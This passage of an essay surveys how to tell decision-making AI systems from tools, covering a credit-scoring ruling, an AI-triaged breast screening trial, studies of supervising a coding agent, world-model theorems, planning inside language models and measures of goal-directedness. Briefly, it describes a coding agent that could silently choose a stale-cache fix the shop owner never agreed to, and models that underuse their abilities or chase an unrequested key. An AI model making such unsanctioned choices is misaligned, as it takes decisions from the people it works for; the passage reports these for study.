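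The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If SCHUFA had automated the analysis stage and left the selection stage to the lender, it had made no decision for the law to restrict.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21), ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score that SCHUFA had calculated, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain the lender's decision.

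On this reasoning, the same score can be a decision when it goes to one lender and advice when it goes to another. The ruling doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score for it to count as a decision, and counting how often the lender follows the score would not measure that reliance. Suppose two lenders both follow SCHUFA's scores 95% of the time. At the first, loan officers read every file and nearly always reach the same conclusion as the score. At the second, nobody opens the files. Sending each lender a few false scores would reveal the difference. The first would catch many of them and the second would catch none, so the score settles the outcome only at the second. This applies the same causal test to the lender's use of the score rather than to the software.

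The Court was concerned with how SCHUFA's score affected the applicant, and even a very simple tool can greatly affect someone. The same issue arises when public authorities rely on scores. The ruling does not make SCHUFA's formula a decision-making system in the sense used in earlier sections, since a formula that multiplies a few facts by fixed weights may have no goal and no way of adapting.

### One radiologist or two

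In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial randomly allocated 105,934 women to either this standard screening or screening in which, in the words of its reports, AI "supported" the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

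The AI supported radiologists in the ordinary sense by helping them detect suspicious findings. It also gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists would read it. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of the field, reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. Health Imaging, a trade news site, reported from the interim results that radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the interim analysis covered 80,033 women. With half of them in each group, that is roughly 1.2 readings per woman with AI and 2.1 without.

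The AI advised the radiologists on whether to call a woman back for more tests, but they made the decision, and at least one of them looked at every scan. The AI's score determined whether a second radiologist would also look. Changing a score from 9 to 10 would have changed the number of readers every time, whatever the first radiologist thought.

The researchers chose the rule by fixing the cut-off in advance, so one could say that the AI carried out their instruction. But the rule didn't determine how many readers a particular scan would have until the AI had scored it. The researchers knew that most scans would have one reader, but not which ones.

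The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the top of the range was an 18% increase. The trial therefore showed that screening with AI was not much worse on this measure, but it did not show that AI prevented any interval cancers.

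Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both. The AI group had higher sensitivity for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

The trial tested the arrangement as a whole, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from help with detection and how much from the choice of readers. The radiologists also knew which scans had AI support, which could have changed how carefully they read them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), the trial's second report, lists four screening sites, all in southwest Sweden, so other countries may get different results. Still, screening caught more cancers with far fewer readings when software took over a choice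 about staffing, which shows that handing a choice to software doesn't have to make the outcome worse.

### Planning and execution in coding sessions

Programmers now share much of their work with agents, and the companies that run the agents can study the records. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026.

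Anthropic had an AI model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. The model sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

The summary fairly describes the average, but Claude still made about three in ten of the planning decisions. The shares also count all decisions equally, so a person who makes one choice that shapes the whole project and leaves nine small ones to Claude would get a share of 10%.

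In a typical session, the person wrote about four prompts, and Claude worked on each before the next. Claude took an average of about ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average was about eight when people made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

People who did some of the thinking themselves also set off long chains of actions. The model also rated each person's expertise in the task, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked Claude to check, and who tended to correct whom. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert at reconciling accounts. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

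Much of this gap reflects differences in the work that novices and experts bring. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the person's occupation and some other factors, each step up the five-point scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 40% more actions and 60% more output, far less than in the raw figures.

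People with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the person had got what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. In comparisons between similar tasks, novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and people with intermediate or greater expertise in 28% to 33%. Most of the difference was between novices and intermediates. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

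Being a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software workers, but this may be because they are more likely to tell Claude they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

These results all depend on a model's reading of transcripts. Anthropic checked some of the model's labels against automatic records, which showed code changes in over 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code. There is no such record of who made a decision. Anthropic also compared the labels with those of a stronger model, which agreed in most sessions, but two models could make the same mistakes. Many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably.

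The method could also account for some of the link between expertise and success, because the model inferred both from the same transcript. Someone whom Claude keeps correcting looks less expert, and their session looks less successful. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone went on to use the code. The study left out sessions that run without a person present, which are a substantial part of all use and presumably the part where people make the fewest decisions along the way.

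### Approving, watching and interrupting

People can leave most execution decisions to an agent and still monitor what it does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. Half of the stretches of unsupervised work lasted less than about 45 seconds before Claude finished or asked a question, or the person interrupted it. The longest stretches grew quickly, however. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

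Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway. The figures don't include how many mistakes went by without an interruption, which we would need to know to judge which kind of supervision works better. Software is also easier to check than most work, because people can run it and see what happens.

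Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the person a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of these stops, and only 11% were to get approval for an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

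### When "how" becomes "what"

Anthropic's model classified choices as planning ("what") or execution ("how"), and some of its classifications are debatable. It counted choosing an approach as planning, although an approach is a way of doing something. It counted choosing a programming language as execution. The language hardly matters for a script that will be run once, but for a program that a company will maintain for ten years, it affects whom the company can hire and what other software the program can work with.

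Choosing how to do a task becomes choosing what to do when the possible methods' results differ in a way the person cares about, and the request didn't settle which result they wanted. Suppose the owner of the shop asks a coding agent to make the stock page load faster. The agent could do this by rewriting a slow database query or by having the page show a saved copy of the stock levels that it updates once an hour. But with the saved copy, a customer could order a kettle that sold out forty minutes ago, a risk the owner never agreed to.

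People can only keep such choices for themselves if they notice them, which may be why knowledge of the subject seemed to help more than knowledge of code. The accountant in Anthropic's example tells Claude exactly which rules the script must enforce, and catches an unusual case that it gets wrong at the end of the month. Someone who knew less about accounts would have left that case to Claude without realising there was a decision to make. The study didn't test this explanation, but it fits the finding that most of the benefit comes with a working knowledge of the field.

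Approving each action is a poor way to catch these choices. The owner might approve a request to edit one file because the edit looks harmless. It would be much more useful to ask whether the page may be an hour out of date, which the owner could answer in a few seconds. The effects can also be hard to undo, even if each edit is easy to reverse, because other parts of the website may come to rely on the saved copy.

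The line between a system that chooses and a tool that carries out instructions also depends on whose purposes one considers. For a health service, whether one radiologist or two read a scan is a question of how to run a screening programme, but for a woman whose scan scored 9, it determines how many doctors look for cancer. Similarly, a lender uses a credit score to find people who will repay, but the score can determine whether an applicant gets the loan. The Court of Justice considered it from the applicant's side.

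## What a system must know, plan and remember to make decisions

When the refund agent asks for a photograph of the cracked kettle, it delays settling the complaint to get evidence. To do this well, it seems to need a way to predict the customer's response, a plan for using the photograph, and a memory of having asked for it. Descriptions of AI agents usually include these traits and a few others, but some systems choose their actions without them, and some tools that only carry out instructions have one or two.

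### Six traits

- A *world model* is information inside a system that predicts what will follow from each action.
- *Planning* is comparing sequences of actions by their predicted results before taking the first one.
- *Memory* is information from earlier steps that can affect later actions.
- *Learning* is a lasting change in a system's policy as a result of experience.
- *Adaptation* is a change in behaviour when the effects of actions change, whether or not the system learns anything lasting.
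- *Initiative* is starting work without a request.

"World model" is the loosest of these terms. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people use it for video generators, simulators and much else, and defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. The narrower definition above excludes some of these representations. For example, Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network for the board game Othello held the state of the board internally, but *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that representing the current board is different from representing the boards that could follow from moves not yet chosen.

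A system doesn't need memory if it sees everything relevant about its situation and already knows how its surroundings work. Zhu explains that the best action then depends only on the present situation and the task. A program that plays noughts and crosses can choose its move from the marks on the board, and would gain nothing from remembering their order. But the refund agent can't tell from a customer's latest message whether it has already asked for a photograph. Memory also helps in unfamiliar surroundings, because the results of past actions show how they work.

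A system can make decisions without learning during use or acting on its own initiative. A chess program that searches ahead by fixed rules plays its thousandth game the same way as its first and waits for its opponent to move, but it still chooses its own moves. It is less clear whether making decisions requires a world model.

### World models and goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any system that can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take several steps must have a world model. The proof applies to a world with a finite number of states. In each state the system chooses from at least two actions, and each action has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state.

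A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, *n*. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The system has what Richens and colleagues call a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The policy must have a limited failure rate, δ. For every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If the best possible policy would deal with the broken machine 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time.

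Given such a policy and nothing else, one can calculate an estimate of every P. For *n* greater than 1, the error is never more than:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an action that works half the time (P = 0.5) and a failure rate of 0.1, this gives:

| Depth of goals the system can handle | Largest possible error in the estimate of P |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 |

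A system that handles goals of depth 11 might therefore contain only a rough estimate, anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. At depth 1,001, the estimate must be between about 0.48 and 0.52. Greater depth can make up for a lot of failure, since even with δ = 0.9 the error at depth 1,001 is at most 0.07.

The formula allows larger errors, relative to the true probability, for rare events. If an action has a certain result only 1% of the time, a system with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101 can be wrong about that probability by up to 1.5 percentage points, so it might have missed the possibility altogether.

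### How either-or goals reveal the model

The proof works by offering the system choices that amount to bets. Suppose a warehouse robot has to push a stiff door, which opens on 30% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then have the door open on at most *r* of ten pushes, or turn right and then have it open on more than *r* of ten. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so the best it can do is pick the likelier result, and its first turn shows which one it picked.

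With *r* = 2, the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice, so the robot should turn right. With *r* = 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it should turn left. An observer who sees the robot switch at 3 can work out, without watching the door, that it opens between about 26% and 36% of the time. With a hundred pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide. A less reliable robot might switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole world model.

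Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained systems on increasingly long records of random behaviour, which let them handle deeper goals. Every system failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula. This is encouraging for the theorem's use in practice, although the test world was very small.

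A second theorem concerns systems that pursue only immediate results. Suppose the robot has to open one of two doors with its next push. It needs to know which door opens more often, but the right choice is the same whether the doors open 30% and 20% of the time or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such a system always chooses perfectly, nobody can use its policy to narrow down any of the probabilities. A system can therefore decide well without a world model if it never has to look beyond the next step.

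The first theorem also depends on assumptions that often fail outside a laboratory. The world's probabilities must stay the same, the system must see its full state, and every state must be reachable from every other. None of these quite holds for the refund agent. Customers' habits change, the agent can't see whether a kettle cracked in the post, and a customer who leaves may never come back. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what a system would have to learn about things it can't observe. The theorem also requires a variety of goals, so it gives no reason to expect a world model in a network that can only try to win at Go.

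### Brooks and the world as its own model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for nearly the opposite view in his essay "Intelligence without representation". As Richens and colleagues summarise it, he held that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from a continual loop of sensing and acting. A robot that turns whenever something is close in front of it can cross a crowded room without a map, because its sensors keep detecting the obstacles.

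Richens and colleagues conclude that no such "model-free" path leads to general agents. They have a good case against the claim about *all* intelligent behaviour, at least in worlds that fit their assumptions. But their theorem is about the information in a policy, not how the system produces its actions, and they accept that it doesn't show that the system plans with its world model. A vast lookup table with a good action for every history and goal would also meet the theorem's conditions. One could extract a world model from the table, even though the table only returns stored entries. So Brooks could still be right that many systems produce intelligent behaviour without consulting a model.

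The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 supposedly showed that anything that controls a system must be a model of it, so even a thermostat would have a model of the room. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that a good controller has a deterministic policy, which could mean taking the same action in every state.

### What adaptation requires

A system that adapts, and so passes the causal test, needs to know what causes what. A falling barometer predicts rain, and people can use it to decide whether to take an umbrella without knowing whether the barometer affects the weather or the weather affects the barometer. But if a child has pushed the needle down, only someone who knows that the weather affects the barometer, and not the other way round, will know to ignore the reading.

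In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if a system does nearly as well as possible after each of a large set of changes to its surroundings, it must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. They also proved the converse, that such a model is enough to work out a good policy after a change. In a later paper, Richens and colleagues add that coping with new surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in familiar ones.

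The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, like taking an umbrella. A refund agent's letters affect what customers do next, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to that agent. The theorem also assumes that a system adapts to a very large set of changes, and a system that adapts to only a few of them may need only a few causal facts. The database query planner, for instance, adapts to a deleted index but not to a faster disk.

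### Plans inside language models

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan ahead, even though it writes one piece of text at a time. Given a first line that ended with "grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its features for "rabbit", the patterns of activity inside the model that represent the word, were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated others, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the earlier wording to fit. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some.

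*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning by two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the model has a representation of a future word that causes it to write that word later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that leads up to the word. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next in any case, so this would not count as backward planning.

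Both conditions are causal because finding a future word inside a model is only weak evidence that the model plans. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 does no planning, even though its next outputs are easy to predict.

Hanna and Ameisen tested models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network) wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. When the researchers switched off its features for the planned word, it did worse on these cases. When they strengthened the same features in examples that models had failed, the models improved a lot.

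Rhyming couplets were harder. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers activated features for another rhyme, it ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it did some forward planning. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than those in the original line, which suggests little backward planning. The largest models did show traces of backward planning in short phrases such as "in the night".

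Other work has also found that a model can hold information about the future without using it as a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates representations that researchers can detect from those that change the output when researchers alter them, and concludes that some models have the first kind without the second. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that in two models the signal for future output weakened sharply the further ahead that output was, but strengthened as the models produced more output. *Before the Choice* adds that when researchers decode an unused option from a model, the decoder may have learned to reconstruct that option on its own.

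The evidence is stronger for more capable models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word that the model could say but may not. When Claude writes a couplet, the pattern for the planned rhyme is present at the start of the line, and swapping it for another word's pattern changes the whole line. The patterns also represent intermediate steps in reasoning. Claude answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but it answers 6 if researchers replace the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant".

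Anthropic then removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text. Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and its rhyming poetry became worse than that of a much smaller model. But Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. Many of a language model's choices, including most of its words, therefore don't depend on the part of the network that plans.

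These plans are all short, covering a line of verse or a few steps of reasoning. The refund agent's plan for the kettle may last several days, and the agent can keep it as written notes in its memory. A model that does little internal planning could still help carry out a long plan written down this way.

### Systems with one trait and not another

Everyday software often has some of these traits without the others. A route planner has a map and estimates of how long each road takes, and it compares many routes, but the driver controls the car. A simple thermostat acts without any model of the room. A spam filter can learn from the messages people mark as junk and move messages by itself, but it doesn't plan.

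In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) found similar combinations in commercial AI. They rated systems on eight scales from 0 to 3, using their own trials and the companies' documents from early 2025. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, scored 2 for reasoning because it revises its approach as it works, but 0 for acting on its environment. Microsoft's Copilot agents scored 0 for reasoning because they handled well-defined tasks in a single pass, but they could run continuously, use other software and remember past sessions.

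| System | Predicts effects of actions | Plans | Remembers | Learns in use | Acts without a person | Selects towards a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | Yes | No, its maker did |
| Spam filter | No | No | Only through what it has learned | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it keeps learning |
| Deep Research | Not rated | Yes | Within a session | Slightly | Only to search | Yes |
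| Copilot agents | Not rated | No | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Depends on the task |

The last column and the entry for how Deep Research acts are judgements based on the definition of a decision-making system. Deep Research chooses what to look up, and looking something up counts as an action. Wissuchek and Zschech, however, call it passive because it changes nothing outside itself.

No other column matches the last one. Whether a system acts without a person is a particularly poor guide to that column, because the thermostat does and the route planner doesn't. Initiative is no better as a guide. On Wissuchek and Zschech's scale, a system that runs continuously within a set goal scores 2, which they call "sophisticated". A thermostat would seem to qualify for that score, while a route planner that waits for a destination would score 0.

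Adaptation most closely matches the distinction between systems that choose actions and tools that carry out instructions. The route planner picks another road when it gets news of a closure, and the spam filter changes its sorting when people start marking newsletters as junk. The thermostat, if connected to a cooler, would keep switching it on in a cold room. Having a world model also matches the distinction, but only for systems that pursue varied goals over many steps. Planning is one way to use a world model, but the Go network can make strong moves without looking ahead. A system needs memory only when the present situation leaves out information relevant to its decision, and learning mainly explains where its policy came from.

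### Profiles instead of two classes

If the traits come apart so easily, sorting systems into two classes may throw away too much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose describing each system by a profile with four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5:

- *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- *Efficacy* is the power to affect an environment, and it depends on how much the system can change and what kind of environment it is in. A system with limited powers in the physical world gets the same level, 3, as one with moderate powers that works through people.
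- *Goal complexity* runs from a single goal that the system pursues directly to many subgoals that it has to balance and put in order.
- *Generality* is the range of tasks that the system can handle.

They gave these levels to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software functions | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
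| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These systems are old, but the table still shows why profiles are useful. The self-driving car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude, but it can only drive. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but less of every other property. Ranking all four on a single scale from tool to agent would hide a difference that might matter to someone supervising them.

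A profile can also record changes that a label would miss. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile once developers connect it to other software. Adding memory, for example, lets it pursue goals that take longer, which raises its goal complexity. The refund agent's efficacy would fall if the shop took away its payment function, even though the model would be the same.

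The levels are rough, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe those for efficacy as only initial guidance. The autonomy scale has a deeper problem because it combines who decides a system's actions with who supervises them. At level 0, a system can act only as its principal, the person or organisation it works for, dictates. At level 5, it performs all its tasks without oversight or control. The shop's refund script does only what the manager's rule dictates, which suggests level 0, but it pays small claims all day with nobody watching, which is close to level 5.

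Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also set one sharp cutoff in their profile, holding that something with no goal at all (level 0 for goal complexity) is not an agent. To place the refund script on that scale, one has to decide whether the goal of settling small claims cheaply belongs to the script or only to the manager who wrote it.

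## Whether decision-making systems have goals

Whether a refund script has a goal, or only the manager who wrote it does, depends on what having a goal means. It could mean that the system behaves as if it had a goal, that it contains something representing the result it is working towards, or that the goal is its own rather than its user's. Even ordinary software can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A route planner behaves as if it had the goal of reaching the airport, and it has the airport stored in its memory, but the goal is the driver's.

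### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett's idea is that a goal is worth attributing to a system when it helps to predict the system's behaviour, and this can be turned into a measurement. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that a supposed goal predicts its behaviour better than chance.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation compares two predictions of the mouse's moves. One assumes that the mouse wants cheese. Since real agents make mistakes, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success such a mouse could have, assume that its moves are otherwise as random as possible, and keep the level that predicts best. Here it gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The other prediction is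 a coin toss. Each prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the move that the mouse made:

Wants cheese: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Coin toss: ln 0.5 = −0.69

Goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

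The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in steps and calculated the score of the best way of moving at each size. The score fell as the target grew, because many ways of moving reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

A system's score for goal-directedness depends heavily on what the supposed goal is about. If the goal can be about the system's own actions, any system that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score, because an observer can say its goal is to do exactly what it does. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore reveal little. For the refund agent, the observer would have to pick something outside the agent, such as whether customers accept the offer. If the observer picks the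 wrong thing, the agent may score low even though it is pursuing something else very consistently.

### Effort and ability

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may not want it much, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

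goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Picking blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower on average, and the model measures blocks well enough to build a 17 cm tower. If it builds a 16 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible improvement over random picking. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds the best tower its measurements allow.

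Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model could measure by giving it that task alone. Every measurement was slightly wrong, but the model could take any number of measurements and average the results. The researchers then simulated the towers that a model with this accuracy would build if it used its ability fully.

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead with a poor arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower to a given plan, but when building was part of a larger task, it did no better than models that were worse at building.

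These models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. Separating effort from ability is still useful, but it assumes that the model understands how the steps fit together, which the transcripts suggest the models nearly always did. It also applies only to the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to finish quickly, for example, it may be serving that goal well when it stops measuring early.

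### A language model in a maze

Someone who walks the wrong way to the station may badly want to get there but have a faulty map. Neither measure allows for this, because neither covers how a system represents its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for such representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

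Researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text, including the walls, its own position and a goal square, and took one step at a time. A search program found the shortest routes, so the researchers could check every step. The model's steps lay on a shortest route 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on grids without obstacles, but a third of its steps were wrong in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was not just following a habit such as heading for one corner.

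The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key served no purpose, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps took it closer to the key. Only about 3% of its steps in these grids were mistakes, and some of those would have led towards the key by chance. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71% against 76%), but with about a hundred runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

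Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. A goal of reaching the square and, to a small extent, collecting keys would probably predict its steps better than the goal in the prompt alone. We can't tell from the steps whether anything inside the model represents the key as worth having.

The researchers trained probes, small networks that predict a particular piece of information from a larger network's activity. Each probe received the coordinates of a square and the model's activity just before reasoning began, and classified the square as wall, open floor, goal or the model's own position. The best probes were right about 75% of the time. Their top prediction for the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but they often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too and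 missed many walls.

After the model reasoned, the probes' accuracy fell to 60%, but the model's next step became easier to recover. Another probe predicted that step correctly 42% of the time before the reasoning and 66% after it. This probe was less accurate on longer plans, predicting all of the next five steps correctly in 7% of cases before the reasoning. Random guessing would be right in 0.1% of cases, but it is a weak baseline because routes often run straight for several squares. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the next step.

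When the model's steps were compared with the recovered maps, an average of 58% of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the map. This suggests that many failures came from a faulty map rather than the lack of a goal. The figure is probably too high, because a blurred map will make some mistakes look correct by chance. Overall, the model's steps fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the maps.

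A model can have a map that includes the goal square without having the goal of reaching it, since a system trying to avoid the square would also need to know where it was. A better test is to change the map inside the model so that the goal appears somewhere else, and see whether the model goes there. Arghal and colleagues tried a version of this by replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model stood elsewhere. The model's steps changed only when they replaced activity in all of its layers at once. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. So researchers can read a map from the model's activity, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses that map to choose its steps.

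One small model in a toy world can show that a language model can encode where its goal is and a few steps towards it. That is enough to refute the view that language models only ever imitate the look of goal-directed text, but it is much less informative about larger models doing real work. A goal like "resolve complaints fairly" has no coordinates for a probe to find, and the refund agent cannot see its whole situation. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid, the model kept doubling back and walking towards dead ends it had already seen. The more powerful GPT-5.1 did the same, and the researchers left partly hidden grids to future work.

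### Several goals for the same behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we cannot objectively determine a system's goal by watching it or by looking inside it. Several of their examples involve a mouse in a grid. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may move just like one that is wandering. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every path leads to the supposed goal, so the mouse's path is not evidence of what it wants.

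These cases are less damaging than they seem, because MacDermott and colleagues already accept that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence rather than the lack of a goal. An experimenter can often get the evidence by putting the cheese back.

Goals that differ only in detail, such as wanting one particular piece of cheese and wanting any piece, are harder to deal with. Further experiments can separate any two such goals, but there will always be goals with even smaller differences left to separate. Only some of these differences matter in practice. The shop would want to know whether its agent aims to satisfy customers or only to close complaints, and it could find out with test customers who stop writing while they are still unhappy.

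Other agents make behavior even harder to predict. Suppose two mice are after the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walks away may be bluffing, or it may have lost the scent. To predict what either will do, an observer has to model what each thinks about the other, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. Much the same problem arises with a refund agent that haggles with customers.

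Looking inside a system can resolve some of these doubts. A recovered map can help distinguish a mouse with no interest in cheese from one that is mistaken about where the cheese is. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different networks may implement the same goal in entirely different ways, so a pattern found in one may be missing from another. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because the networks only sorted points into two groups, which is hardly pursuing a goal, and because, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the failure may be due to the classifier. Arghal and colleagues largely avoided the problem of differences between networks by training and using their probes on the same model.

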